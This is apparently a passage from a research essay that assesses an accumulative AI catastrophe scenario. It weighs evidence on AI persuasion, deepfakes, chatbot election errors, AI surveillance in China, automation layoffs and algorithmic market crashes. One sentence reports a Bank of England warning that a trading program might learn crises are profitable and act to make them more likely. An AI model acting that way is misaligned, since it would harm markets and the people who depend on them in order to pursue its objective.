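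| Donations to Save the Children, 2026 | 21 pence more of a £1 bonus | Nothing detectable after about 4.5 months |

A shift of 1.9 points is large for a single 15-minute conversation. But if a fifth of a country's adults had one such conversation, average opinion would move by only about 0.4 points, and by less if the opposing side used chatbots too.

Repeated conversations could matter more. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each conversation shifts them by 10 points, and 40 per cent of any shift survives to the next month. The total shift would level off at about 17 points. These figures are only an illustration, because Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

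Propagandists also have to get people to listen. The participants in these experiments were paid, and few people will volunteer for a long political argument with a stranger's chatbot. Suspicion may also protect some people. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT's attempts to correct economic misconceptions were less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

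Chatbots can also bring people together. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that polarization fell after people talked to a chatbot that defied their expectations of political partisans. According to the paper, however, committed partisans may never seek out such a chatbot. Propagandists have the same difficulty finding an audience.

### From false beliefs to general distrust

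AI persuasion works because people believe what the AI tells them. In the contest with the debaters, participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. This excessive trust is the opposite of the distrust that the perfect storm scenario requires. A persuasive AI could still spread distrust by arguing that the authorities were lying. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories, as well as research in which it talked people out of them.

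Deepfakes could create distrust more directly, by making people doubt true recordings. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested this in 2020 by showing about 2,000 people in Britain a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Viewers who saw the clip without an explanation were no more likely to be fooled than those who saw a version that revealed it was fake. But they were more often unsure whether it was real, and people who were unsure had less trust in news on social media. Kasirzadeh describes roughly this mechanism, but the effect was small and came from a single video, and a person who learns to doubt social media may still believe an emergency broadcast.

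Warnings about deepfakes may do similar damage. In experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that people who read such a warning became more likely to dismiss real political videos as fake, but no better at spotting fakes. Journalists and officials trying to protect the public may therefore cause some of the distrust.

Politicians can exploit this doubt by calling true reports fake, an advantage known as the *liar's dividend*. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. False denials won back some support for politicians when the scandal was reported in text, but generally failed when it was shown on video. People evidently still trusted video, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video was easy to make, so the result may not hold today.

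### Elections up to November 2026

Researchers mostly didn't find the serious trouble they had expected deepfakes to cause in the 2024 elections. The Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and saw no clear sign that they changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan, whose case for adaptation appeared earlier, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

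According to CyberScoop, campaigns were using deepfakes of their opponents by the November 2026 US midterms. Much of the research, however, measured how chatbots misinform people by accident. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disputed parts of the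 findings.

Other tests produced higher figures, partly because they counted different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found problems in 29 per cent of answers, but more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. Twelve per cent of answers were inaccurate or outdated, which is close to the figure in NPR's report. A Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

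Chatbots did better against deliberate falsehoods. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students with an ordinary search engine did as well.

All these tests counted wrong answers. None measured whether voters acted on those answers or lost trust in elections. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, but it gives them a new reason for distrust only if they discover the mistake, and even then they may just stop asking chatbots about elections.

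### Is the alarm justified?

Several researchers think that fear of misinformation exceeds its measured effects. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that generative AI would change little, because people who want false stories can already find more than they could read. Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Nature* in 2024 and concluded that most people see little false content online, and that those who see a lot are a small fringe who look for it.

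The long decline in trust also supports the sceptics. In the mid-1960s, about three-quarters of Americans told pollsters they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. By the early 2020s, before generative AI was widespread, only about a fifth did. AI cannot have caused that fall, and the United States continued to function while it happened.

The best reply is that past elections did not test today's systems. The deepfakes of 2024 were mostly images, recordings and short videos, and AI persuades better in conversation. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to talk with voters. Election results are also a poor measure of trust, since voters on both sides can lose faith in the count without changing their votes.

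Suspicion of manipulation can also do damage when nobody can measure the manipulation. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The campaign seems to have relied more on networks of accounts and paid promotion than on AI. Many Romanians saw the annulment as an attack on democracy. But the country held a new election within six months, and the losing candidate's appeal failed.

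Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, and false information ranked among the five most severe. Its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, fell below 10 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. These estimates are opinions, and a catastrophe on this scale could still fall far short of civilizational collapse.

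The reply gives good reason not to treat the quiet elections of 2024 as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that AI has reduced trust across a whole society. Defenders of the perfect storm scenario would need evidence that it has.

### What Covid showed about trust

There is better evidence that trust affects a crisis response, much of it from the Covid-19 pandemic. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted one another, had fewer infections, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as income and population density. High-trust countries also vaccinated more people where vaccines were widely available. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per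 cent, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40 per cent.

Trust could accompany low infection rates without causing them, because people tend to trust a government that works well, and such a government is also likely to manage a pandemic well. Comparisons between countries also can't show whether the trusting individuals were the ones who took precautions. And differences in trust between countries have mostly lasted for generations, so a sudden loss of trust caused by AI might have larger or smaller effects than those differences do.

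Studies of behaviour within countries help with some of these problems. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov used phone location data to compare European regions before and after governments imposed lockdowns in March 2020. People cut non-essential trips more in regions where they had trusted politicians more before the pandemic. Permanent differences between regions cannot explain this change by themselves, but those regions may also have had more people who could work from home.

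Misinformation probably reduced vaccination as well. When Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed false claims about Covid vaccines to people in Britain and the United States, the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points. But Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 that Facebook posts that made vaccines look dangerous but weren't marked as false by fact-checkers did about 46 times as much damage as marked posts, because many more people saw the unmarked ones. One of the most widely seen was a newspaper's accurate report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination. So even if a country removed every AI-generated falsehood, many people could still refuse vaccines.

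Distrust can also prolong a crisis without making it permanent. In 2018, Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and found that a quarter did not believe the disease was real. People with little trust in institutions were less willing to accept a vaccine or seek medical care. Armed groups attacked treatment centres. The outbreak killed more than 2,200 people, but health workers ended it in 2020.

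### From a pandemic to a blackout

Controlling a pandemic takes more public cooperation than ending a blackout. To slow a virus, millions of people have to change their habits for months, whereas a few thousand engineers can restart a grid. Trust would matter more in a blackout if it lasted for weeks and officials had to ration food and water or persuade people to leave cities.

A blackout would also interrupt the manipulation. Most phones would run out of power within a day or two, so new deepfakes and chatbots would reach few people, and only the distrust that already existed could do harm. But official messages would be harder to receive, and rumours would still spread by word of mouth.

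Hurricane Helene, which cut power and roads in western North Carolina in 2024, shows how distrust can hinder relief work. False rumours spread that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, was seizing land and withholding aid. After reports of threats, the agency briefly stopped sending staff from door to door in some places. Distrust of the government did not stop neighbours, churches and volunteers from providing a great deal of help. People would cope much worse if they also distrusted their neighbours, as the Covid figures suggest, but AI disinformation usually attacks politicians and institutions instead.

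The evidence therefore supports treating AI-driven distrust as a risk factor much better than it supports step 4 as Kasirzadeh wrote it. Distrust could plausibly raise the death toll of a long blackout and slow the recovery, but the Covid and Ebola responses, though far from perfect, still worked in countries with very little trust. The weakest part of the argument is the earlier claim that persuasion leads to distrust. AI can shift an opinion by several points in 15 minutes, but hardly anyone has measured whether years of exposure to AI-generated content make people less willing to believe a true warning or help a stranger.

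## Does AI surveillance lead to breakdown or to firmer control?

Surveillance is another source of distrust in the perfect storm scenario. People censor themselves because they feel watched, and they stop trusting their government when they discover it has spied on them. Kasirzadeh also describes a feedback loop in which citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken.

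But governments often introduce surveillance to prevent unrest. If it works, the country should have fewer riots and its rulers should be harder to remove. That would be terrible for many citizens, but it would not be the breakdown Kasirzadeh describes.

### Self-censorship

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. Kasirzadeh cites it as evidence that self-censorship correlates directly with the introduction of AI surveillance, but the study did not measure a correlation. It also deliberately did not separate AI from older methods such as informers, because governments use them together.

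The interviewees were opposition politicians, activists, journalists and others who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Their accounts are detailed and convincing. An artist in Zimbabwe turned down well-paid work for fear of clashing with the authorities, and a Ugandan who used to speak plainly on television now had "to talk in parables". But these people had unusual reasons to be afraid, especially in Zimbabwe, where the government's opponents risk torture and disappearance. The interviews can't show how common self-censorship is among other citizens, or how much of it would remain without the threat of violence.

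There is some evidence from democracies too. Researchers found that after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, people searched less for information that might look suspicious, and fewer people visited Wikipedia articles about terrorism. This suggests that surveillance can affect people who have never attended a protest, although reading less about terrorism is a much smaller change than abandoning politics.

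Many interviewees in Uganda and Zimbabwe also said that surveillance had made activists suspicious of one another. One had stopped organising big demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends instead. Kasirzadeh could fairly count this suspicion as lost trust, but it also makes mass protest less likely.

Self-censorship might do more damage by hiding problems. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat group about a new illness that turned out to be Covid-19. Police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading false information. A society in which doctors and engineers keep quiet is less able to respond to emergencies, even if it has little unrest.

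### When people find out

Kasirzadeh cites Greece and Poland, which offer a partial test of what happens when people discover surveillance. In Greece, journalists and politicians learned in 2022 that someone had targeted their phones with Predator spyware, and that the intelligence service had tapped an opposition leader's phone. The head of the service and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned, but the governing party comfortably won the next election. In Poland, where the authorities had used Pegasus spyware against opponents, the governing party lost power in 2023 and the new government began investigating the surveillance.

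Neither scandal led to general disorder. It is hard to tell how much either reduced trust in government, because voters had many other concerns, including a deadly train crash in Greece. The cases also provide little evidence about AI, since this kind of spyware works by breaking into individual phones.

East Germany provides stronger evidence that surveillance reduces trust. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring areas in which the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited different numbers of informers. Years after reunification, people in areas that had had more informers still trusted one another and institutions less. But Stasi informers were often friends or colleagues, and learning that a friend informed on you may well be more damaging than learning about a camera.

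People may also tolerate surveillance until they learn what it is for. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two online experiments in China, each with more than 1,000 participants. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance, and some also read that the state uses it to monitor the population or repress dissidents. Those who read about these uses were less willing to support surveillance, especially when it involved their smartphones. This supports the claim that people trust a government less when they discover its surveillance, but withdrawing support in a survey is much easier than resisting the state.

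### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence that AI surveillance suppresses unrest. The economists combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They identified which contracts went to facial-recognition companies, and which of those came from the police and other security agencies.

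Local security agencies bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might therefore make the technology look useless or even harmful. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunderstorms affects whether it also breaks out in a particular city. The economists used this to test whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

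A one-standard-deviation increase in the security agencies' stock of AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

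The estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis the data fit anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Although weather is random, AI purchases are not, so some other difference between cities could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

Their findings reverse part of Kasirzadeh's feedback loop. Unrest leads to more surveillance, as she says, but the surveillance then reduces unrest. A second loop strengthens the state, because its purchases of surveillance tools help to pay for better ones. Companies that won security contracts in restless areas were producing almost 49 per cent more software two years later, including commercial products, and were about three times as likely to start exporting.

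### Software still needs people

Later work broadly supports the view that software matters more than cameras. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras in China and compared them with records of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone discouraged protests only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a few streets away. The paper's explanation is that police can use facial recognition to find organisers before a protest grows, whereas cameras alone mostly make people avoid the areas they cover.

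People still do much of the work of surveillance. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each watch over a small neighbourhood, visit households and settle disputes. According to Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*, having more grid workers makes complaints less likely to grow into unrest, but having more cameras does not. A worker can reassure the person complaining or promise that someone will deal with the problem.

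Grid workers may also neglect their duties, so some cities now use AI to watch them too. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who found fewer protests in cities that used tools such as GPS tracking to check that the workers were on patrol. This could affect how long a regime lasts, because rulers depend on people who may shirk or change sides. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns that digital control also gives protesters fewer chances to win over a regime's supporters.

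Other governments may find China's results hard to copy. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that imported Chinese equipment will improve their surveillance, but that China's system also depends on the Communist Party's organisation. A dictator with cameras but no equivalent of China's grid workers might get much less from the equipment.

Fewer protests also don't guarantee a lasting regime. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. Surveillance of officials and officers might prevent coups too, but the studies of Chinese protests didn't test this. The data on China's AI purchases cover only seven years, far too short a period to show that AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

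### Calmer streets and stronger rulers

If AI surveillance reduces unrest, it makes the riots that follow the blackout and market crash in step 3 of the crisis sequence less likely. It could also weaken step 4, because a government that can force people to obey a curfew or accept rationing needs their trust less. But it also strengthens the route to concentrated power that Bales describes. Evidence that surveillance reduces unrest therefore makes the crisis sequence less likely and concentrated power more likely, so it can't count as evidence for both.

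Kasirzadeh could reasonably reply that facial recognition needs electricity, which fails in her scenario. A long blackout would disable most cameras, phones and police databases just when people had the most reason to protest. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. A government that had relied on software for years might not have enough officers to patrol the streets during a blackout. It would still have its army, though, and the opponents it had already jailed could not lead a revolt.

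Almost all the evidence for suppression comes from China. A democracy that adopted the same technology might lose more trust and gain less control, since its police can't detain people merely for planning a protest and its newspapers can expose abuses. Surveillance could therefore strengthen autocracies and weaken democracies, which is consistent with the research so far. The perfect storm scenario assumes that surveillance affects both kinds of government in much the same way.

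### Does discontent break out later?

Surveillance might only postpone unrest. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people under a repressive government hide their real opinions, so nobody knows how many others share them. A small protest can reveal that the government has little support, and millions may join within weeks. East Germany in 1989 had one of the densest networks of informers in history, and its government still fell within months of the first large demonstrations.

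Surveillance may even provoke resistance. Hager and Krakowski (2024), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, studied the secret police in communist Poland. They originally found that communities with more secret police officers had more protests, apparently because surveillance angered people and gave them a reason to prove they were not informers. To test whether the police caused the protests, they used the fact that the secret police had managed to recruit priests as spies in some places but not in others. After they corrected an error in this test, the estimated effect fell by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. They note that the sample was small and that their other evidence still supports the link, but the overall evidence is now much weaker.

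Despite years of investment in surveillance, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns in November 2022, often holding up blank sheets of paper. The government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks. This shows that surveillance doesn't always prevent large protests and that protest can still correct a policy. Companies and officials have since worked on detecting protests sooner. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes one such product, and China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* reports that a police academy has proposed using cameras and sound sensors to detect crowds that might become protests.

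Fear may also wear off. In another paper, *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan argue that people obey less as they get used to surveillance and revise their estimates of the risk. If so, governments would have to keep punishing people or adopt more intrusive tools to maintain compliance.

Even if discontent breaks out later, it may bring down only the government. East Germany's revolution was largely peaceful, and the country's hospitals, railways and power stations kept running. In Syria, by contrast, feared security services helped keep the Assad family in power for four decades, but the protests of 2011 led to a civil war that ruined much of the country. The outcome seems to depend less on how much discontent has built up than on whether the army shoots, whether opponents have weapons and whether foreign governments intervene. Surveillance could therefore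 plausibly contribute to local collapse by delaying unrest, but there is little evidence that it makes collapse more likely overall.

### What rights infringement adds

Much of what the scenario counts as rights infringement, such as lost privacy and self-censorship, only restates the harm of surveillance. Asking which harms could happen without surveillance is a simple way to identify the rest.

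Discrimination by AI systems can create distrust and anger even without extensive surveillance. Kasirzadeh mentions systems that single people out unfairly, with little transparency or accountability. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The parents suffered because officials acted on bad judgements about them, and they would have suffered just as much if the state had collected only the information any tax office needs.

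A government can take away political rights without any surveillance, by banning demonstrations, closing newspapers or ignoring courts, though AI can make such measures easier to enforce. The loss of these rights matters to the accumulative hypothesis because people use them to correct other harms. Persistent lawyers, journalists and members of parliament brought the Dutch scandal to light. In a country where they could not do their work, the tax authority might have gone on accusing innocent parents for many more years.

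## Can job losses and market crashes feed on themselves?

In the perfect storm scenario, economic damage could reinforce itself in two ways. In the *employment loop*, workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, so companies sell less and try to cut costs by replacing more workers. This would take years and weaken the economy before the blackout. In the *market loop*, automated traders respond to falling prices by selling, which pushes prices down further. This can happen in minutes and matters most in step 2, when the blackout sets off a crash.

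### From layoffs to a financial crisis

The fullest account of the employment loop is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published it in February 2026, written as a memo from June 2028, and described it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the memo, companies start replacing office workers with AI in 2026. Profits and share prices rise at first, and the companies spend much of the savings on more AI. The people they lay off take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up earning $45,000 driving for Uber, and newcomers like her push down other drivers' pay. Office workers who still have jobs save more in case they are next. The drop in spending hurts shops and restaurants badly because the top 10 per cent of American earners do more than half of all consumer spending.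 In the memo, a 2 per cent fall in office employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent.

Citrini argues that companies will buy more AI even when their sales fall, because AI replaces a larger expense. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI might switch to $70 million and $20 million, which would quadruple its AI budget but cut its total costs by $15 million. Weak sales would therefore speed up automation, and Citrini concludes that the loop has "no natural brake".

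The trouble then spreads to lenders. Software companies default on their loans because their customers can now build the same products with AI, and life insurers turn out to hold many of those loans. Homeowners with excellent credit records struggle to pay mortgages that depend on 30 years of steady salaries. Tax revenue falls just as more people need help, and politicians argue about what to do. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has lost 38 per cent of its value.

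These figures are terrible but not unprecedented. US unemployment reached 10 per cent in 2009 and almost 15 per cent in April 2020, and share prices fell by more than half in the 2008 financial crisis. The memo ends with the loop still running, but it describes a severe recession, and Citrini itself writes that "repricing is not the same as collapse".

Actual share prices fell in the days after the scenario was published. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this was perhaps the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Many investors and economists thought the scenario far-fetched, and a White House economist called it "science fiction",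 according to Claims Journal (2026).

### Why companies might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to explain why companies would keep destroying their own customers' incomes even when they all foresee the danger.

Suppose a company saves $70 by using AI to do a task for $30 instead of paying a worker $100. The worker spent half of any income on the industry's products, and a new job or benefits replace only 30 per cent of the lost wage, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $31.50. Before the cost of installing the AI, automation is worth $66.50 to the company but only $35 to the industry. If installation costs more than $35 but less than $66.50, then whatever its rivals do, each company earns more by automating, although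 all of them would earn more if none did.

As long as it pays to automate some tasks but not all of them, the excess share of tasks that companies automate is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

where ℓ is the industry's lost sales per automated task, N is the number of companies, and k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and would not automate too much. With very many companies and the wages and costs above, they would automate twice as many tasks as would be best for their joint profits.

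This explains well why foresight might not stop the loop, but it doesn't show that the loop ends in collapse. In the basic model, companies choose only once how much to automate, so there are no repeated rounds of layoffs. The lost demand also lowers prices and profits but leaves output unchanged.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation, equal to the lost sales, would fully correct the problem. A universal basic income would leave each company's incentive to automate unchanged, but it could still do a lot to prevent a collapse, because people could buy groceries even if companies had automated too much.

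### Brakes on the employment loop

The most detailed reply to Citrini is *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), from the trading firm Citadel Securities. It lists several things that would slow a downward spiral, beginning with lower prices. If AI reduces the cost of a will from $500 to $50, the customer has $450 left to spend elsewhere, and whoever receives it may need to hire staff. Lower prices help people in debt much less, since a mortgage payment usually stays the same when prices and wages fall.

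Owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but owners can invest their profits and governments can tax them. Automating office work on the scale Citrini describes would take far more computing power than exists now. If that power became more expensive than human workers for some tasks, companies would keep the workers for those tasks.

Citadel Securities adds that if the economy produces more, someone must be buying more, because economists count everything produced as some kind of spending. This fairly corrects Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. But the buyers could be companies building data centres while households cut back. Output also eventually falls in Citrini's scenario, which is consistent with the accounting rule.

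New kinds of work are less certain to slow this cycle. They have replaced lost jobs for two centuries, but earlier machines could not learn the new occupations as they appeared. Citrini and Kasirzadeh both assume that AI will take most of the new jobs too.

Governments can break the loop more directly by replacing lost income. In April 2020, American employers cut more than 20 million jobs, yet total personal income rose that month because the government sent payments to most households and increased unemployment benefits. Citrini correctly objects that lower interest rates cannot make a product manager competitive with an AI that costs $200 a month. But the loop continues only if people stop spending, and replacing their income keeps them spending even if their jobs never return.

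But such payments would have to continue for many years, and a government that relies on taxing wages would have to tax profits or the use of AI instead. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, governments propose a universal basic income, but politics and companies' resistance to the necessary taxes keep it too small to work.

### The labour market in 2026

Citrini's scenario included dates, so it can be compared with events so far. It imagined US job openings falling below 5.5 million in October 2026, with sharp falls in software, finance and consulting. The actual figure was 7.7 million, the highest since May 2024, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026), and layoffs were near historic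 lows.

November looked worse, with employers cutting 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, but only because people left the workforce, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Wages rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly weak". Neither description fits a spiral of layoffs, in which employers would dismiss more and more people.

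Young workers have more reason to worry. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. The gap had widened steadily for a year, mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. Some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern weakens when they adjust for education.

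In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Graduates could still be missing out on jobs exposed to AI if they are taking other jobs instead. They may be disappointed and paid less, but they would still have money to spend. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but fewer contracts were ending too, and companies that used AI intensively had not reduced their total staff compared with others.

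The loss of income also seems small so far. Edlich and Slok (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that slower wage growth in exposed occupations costs 5.8 million American workers $28 billion a year, which is just over 0.1 per cent of US consumer spending. They found the largest effect among the lowest-paid workers and no significant effect among top earners, whose spending matters most in Citrini's version. Even this loss is uncertain, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted hiring rather than base pay.

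In a summer survey of 1,250 American workers, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About twice as many said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI.

The perfect storm scenario's loss of nearly 40 per cent of jobs would be far larger. In the United States it would mean losing roughly 64 million jobs, or about 400,000 a month from 2027 to 2040, with few new ones to replace them. Farming's share of American employment fell by almost as much, from about 40 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000, but that took a century, and other industries were hiring. The calm of 2026 suggests that the employment loop has not yet started, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s because AI is improving so quickly.

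### When trading programs sell together

The market loop has already happened without modern AI. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with investors nervous about Greek debt, an investment company used a program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. According to US regulators, the program sold faster when trading was busier, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This made trading look busier, so the program sold even faster.

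Within minutes the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day, and some shares sold for a cent. Then an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the Dow recovered most of its losses before the close. Nothing had happened to the companies, so anyone with cash could see their shares were cheap.

A market loop is more dangerous when the sellers have borrowed money. British pension funds had borrowed against government bonds, and when bond prices fell in September 2022, lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which lowered prices further and led to more demands. The Bank of England stopped this by buying £19.3 billion of bonds over about two weeks. Without it, investors attracted by the low prices might not have bought enough in time.

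AI could make such episodes more common if many companies use similar models that all sell at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned about this in 2024 and reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might lead companies to take similar positions and amplify shocks. The committee added that a trading program might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

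These are warnings about what could happen, and some evidence points the other way. In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. But they could herd when the economists told them to maximise profits, as a trading company would.

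Trading halts give people time to check what is happening. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, American exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. They pause again at 13 per cent and close for the day at 20 per cent. Halts cannot help a company that has run out of cash, so central banks also lend to solvent banks during a panic. In October 1987, when many investors used programs that sold as prices fell, US shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day. The Federal Reserve promised to supply cash, and the economy grew the following year.

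A collapse in the price of AI companies might do more lasting damage than AI traders. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that these companies' shares looked expensive and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. Investment in AI helped the US economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC News. If that investment stopped, builders and manufacturers would lose work, and one of the main things slowing the employment loop would be gone.

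### What a long blackout would add

Kasirzadeh has the blackout cause economic crashes within a short time. Past blackouts have been too brief to do this:

| Event | Who lost power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| North-eastern United States and Canada, August 2003 | About 50 million people, most for no more than two days | About $6 billion |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | About 60 million people, for less than a day | €1.6 billion in Spain |
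| Invented cyberattack on the north-eastern United States (Lloyd's, 2015) | 93 million people, some for weeks | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |

The Spanish loss was about 0.1 per cent of the country's annual output. The insurance market Lloyd's of London developed its scenario with the University of Cambridge. In the mildest version, malware damages 50 generators, and the loss per person is about 20 times as large as in 2003. Long blackouts cost much more than short ones because food spoils, water pumps stop and companies run out of cash. But even a trillion dollars, which Lloyd's counted over five years, was less than 6 per cent of one year's US output at the time.

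A blackout might also prevent a market crash for a while, since exchanges can close and traders without power cannot sell. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Stock Exchange stayed shut until 17 September. The Federal Reserve, which normally lent banks a few hundred million dollars at most, lent them about $45 billion on 12 September. The Dow fell 7 per cent on the day trading resumed but regained the loss within two months.

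Payments would be a more serious problem than share prices. Without power or working networks, people could not use bank cards and employers could not pay wages. Central banks can stop a panic by lending freely and postponing debts, but they cannot supply missing food, fuel or electricity. This limit is the best argument for step 2. But the blackout itself would cause the shortages, so AI-driven trading would add little to them.

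The length of the blackout matters more than the state of the markets. If a blackout stopped all production for four weeks in countries that account for 60 per cent of the world economy, the direct loss would be about 4.6 per cent of a year's world output, compared with a fall of about 3 per cent in 2020. The indirect losses could be much larger, especially if many people died or companies failed before power returned. But most factories and skills would survive, so production could resume.

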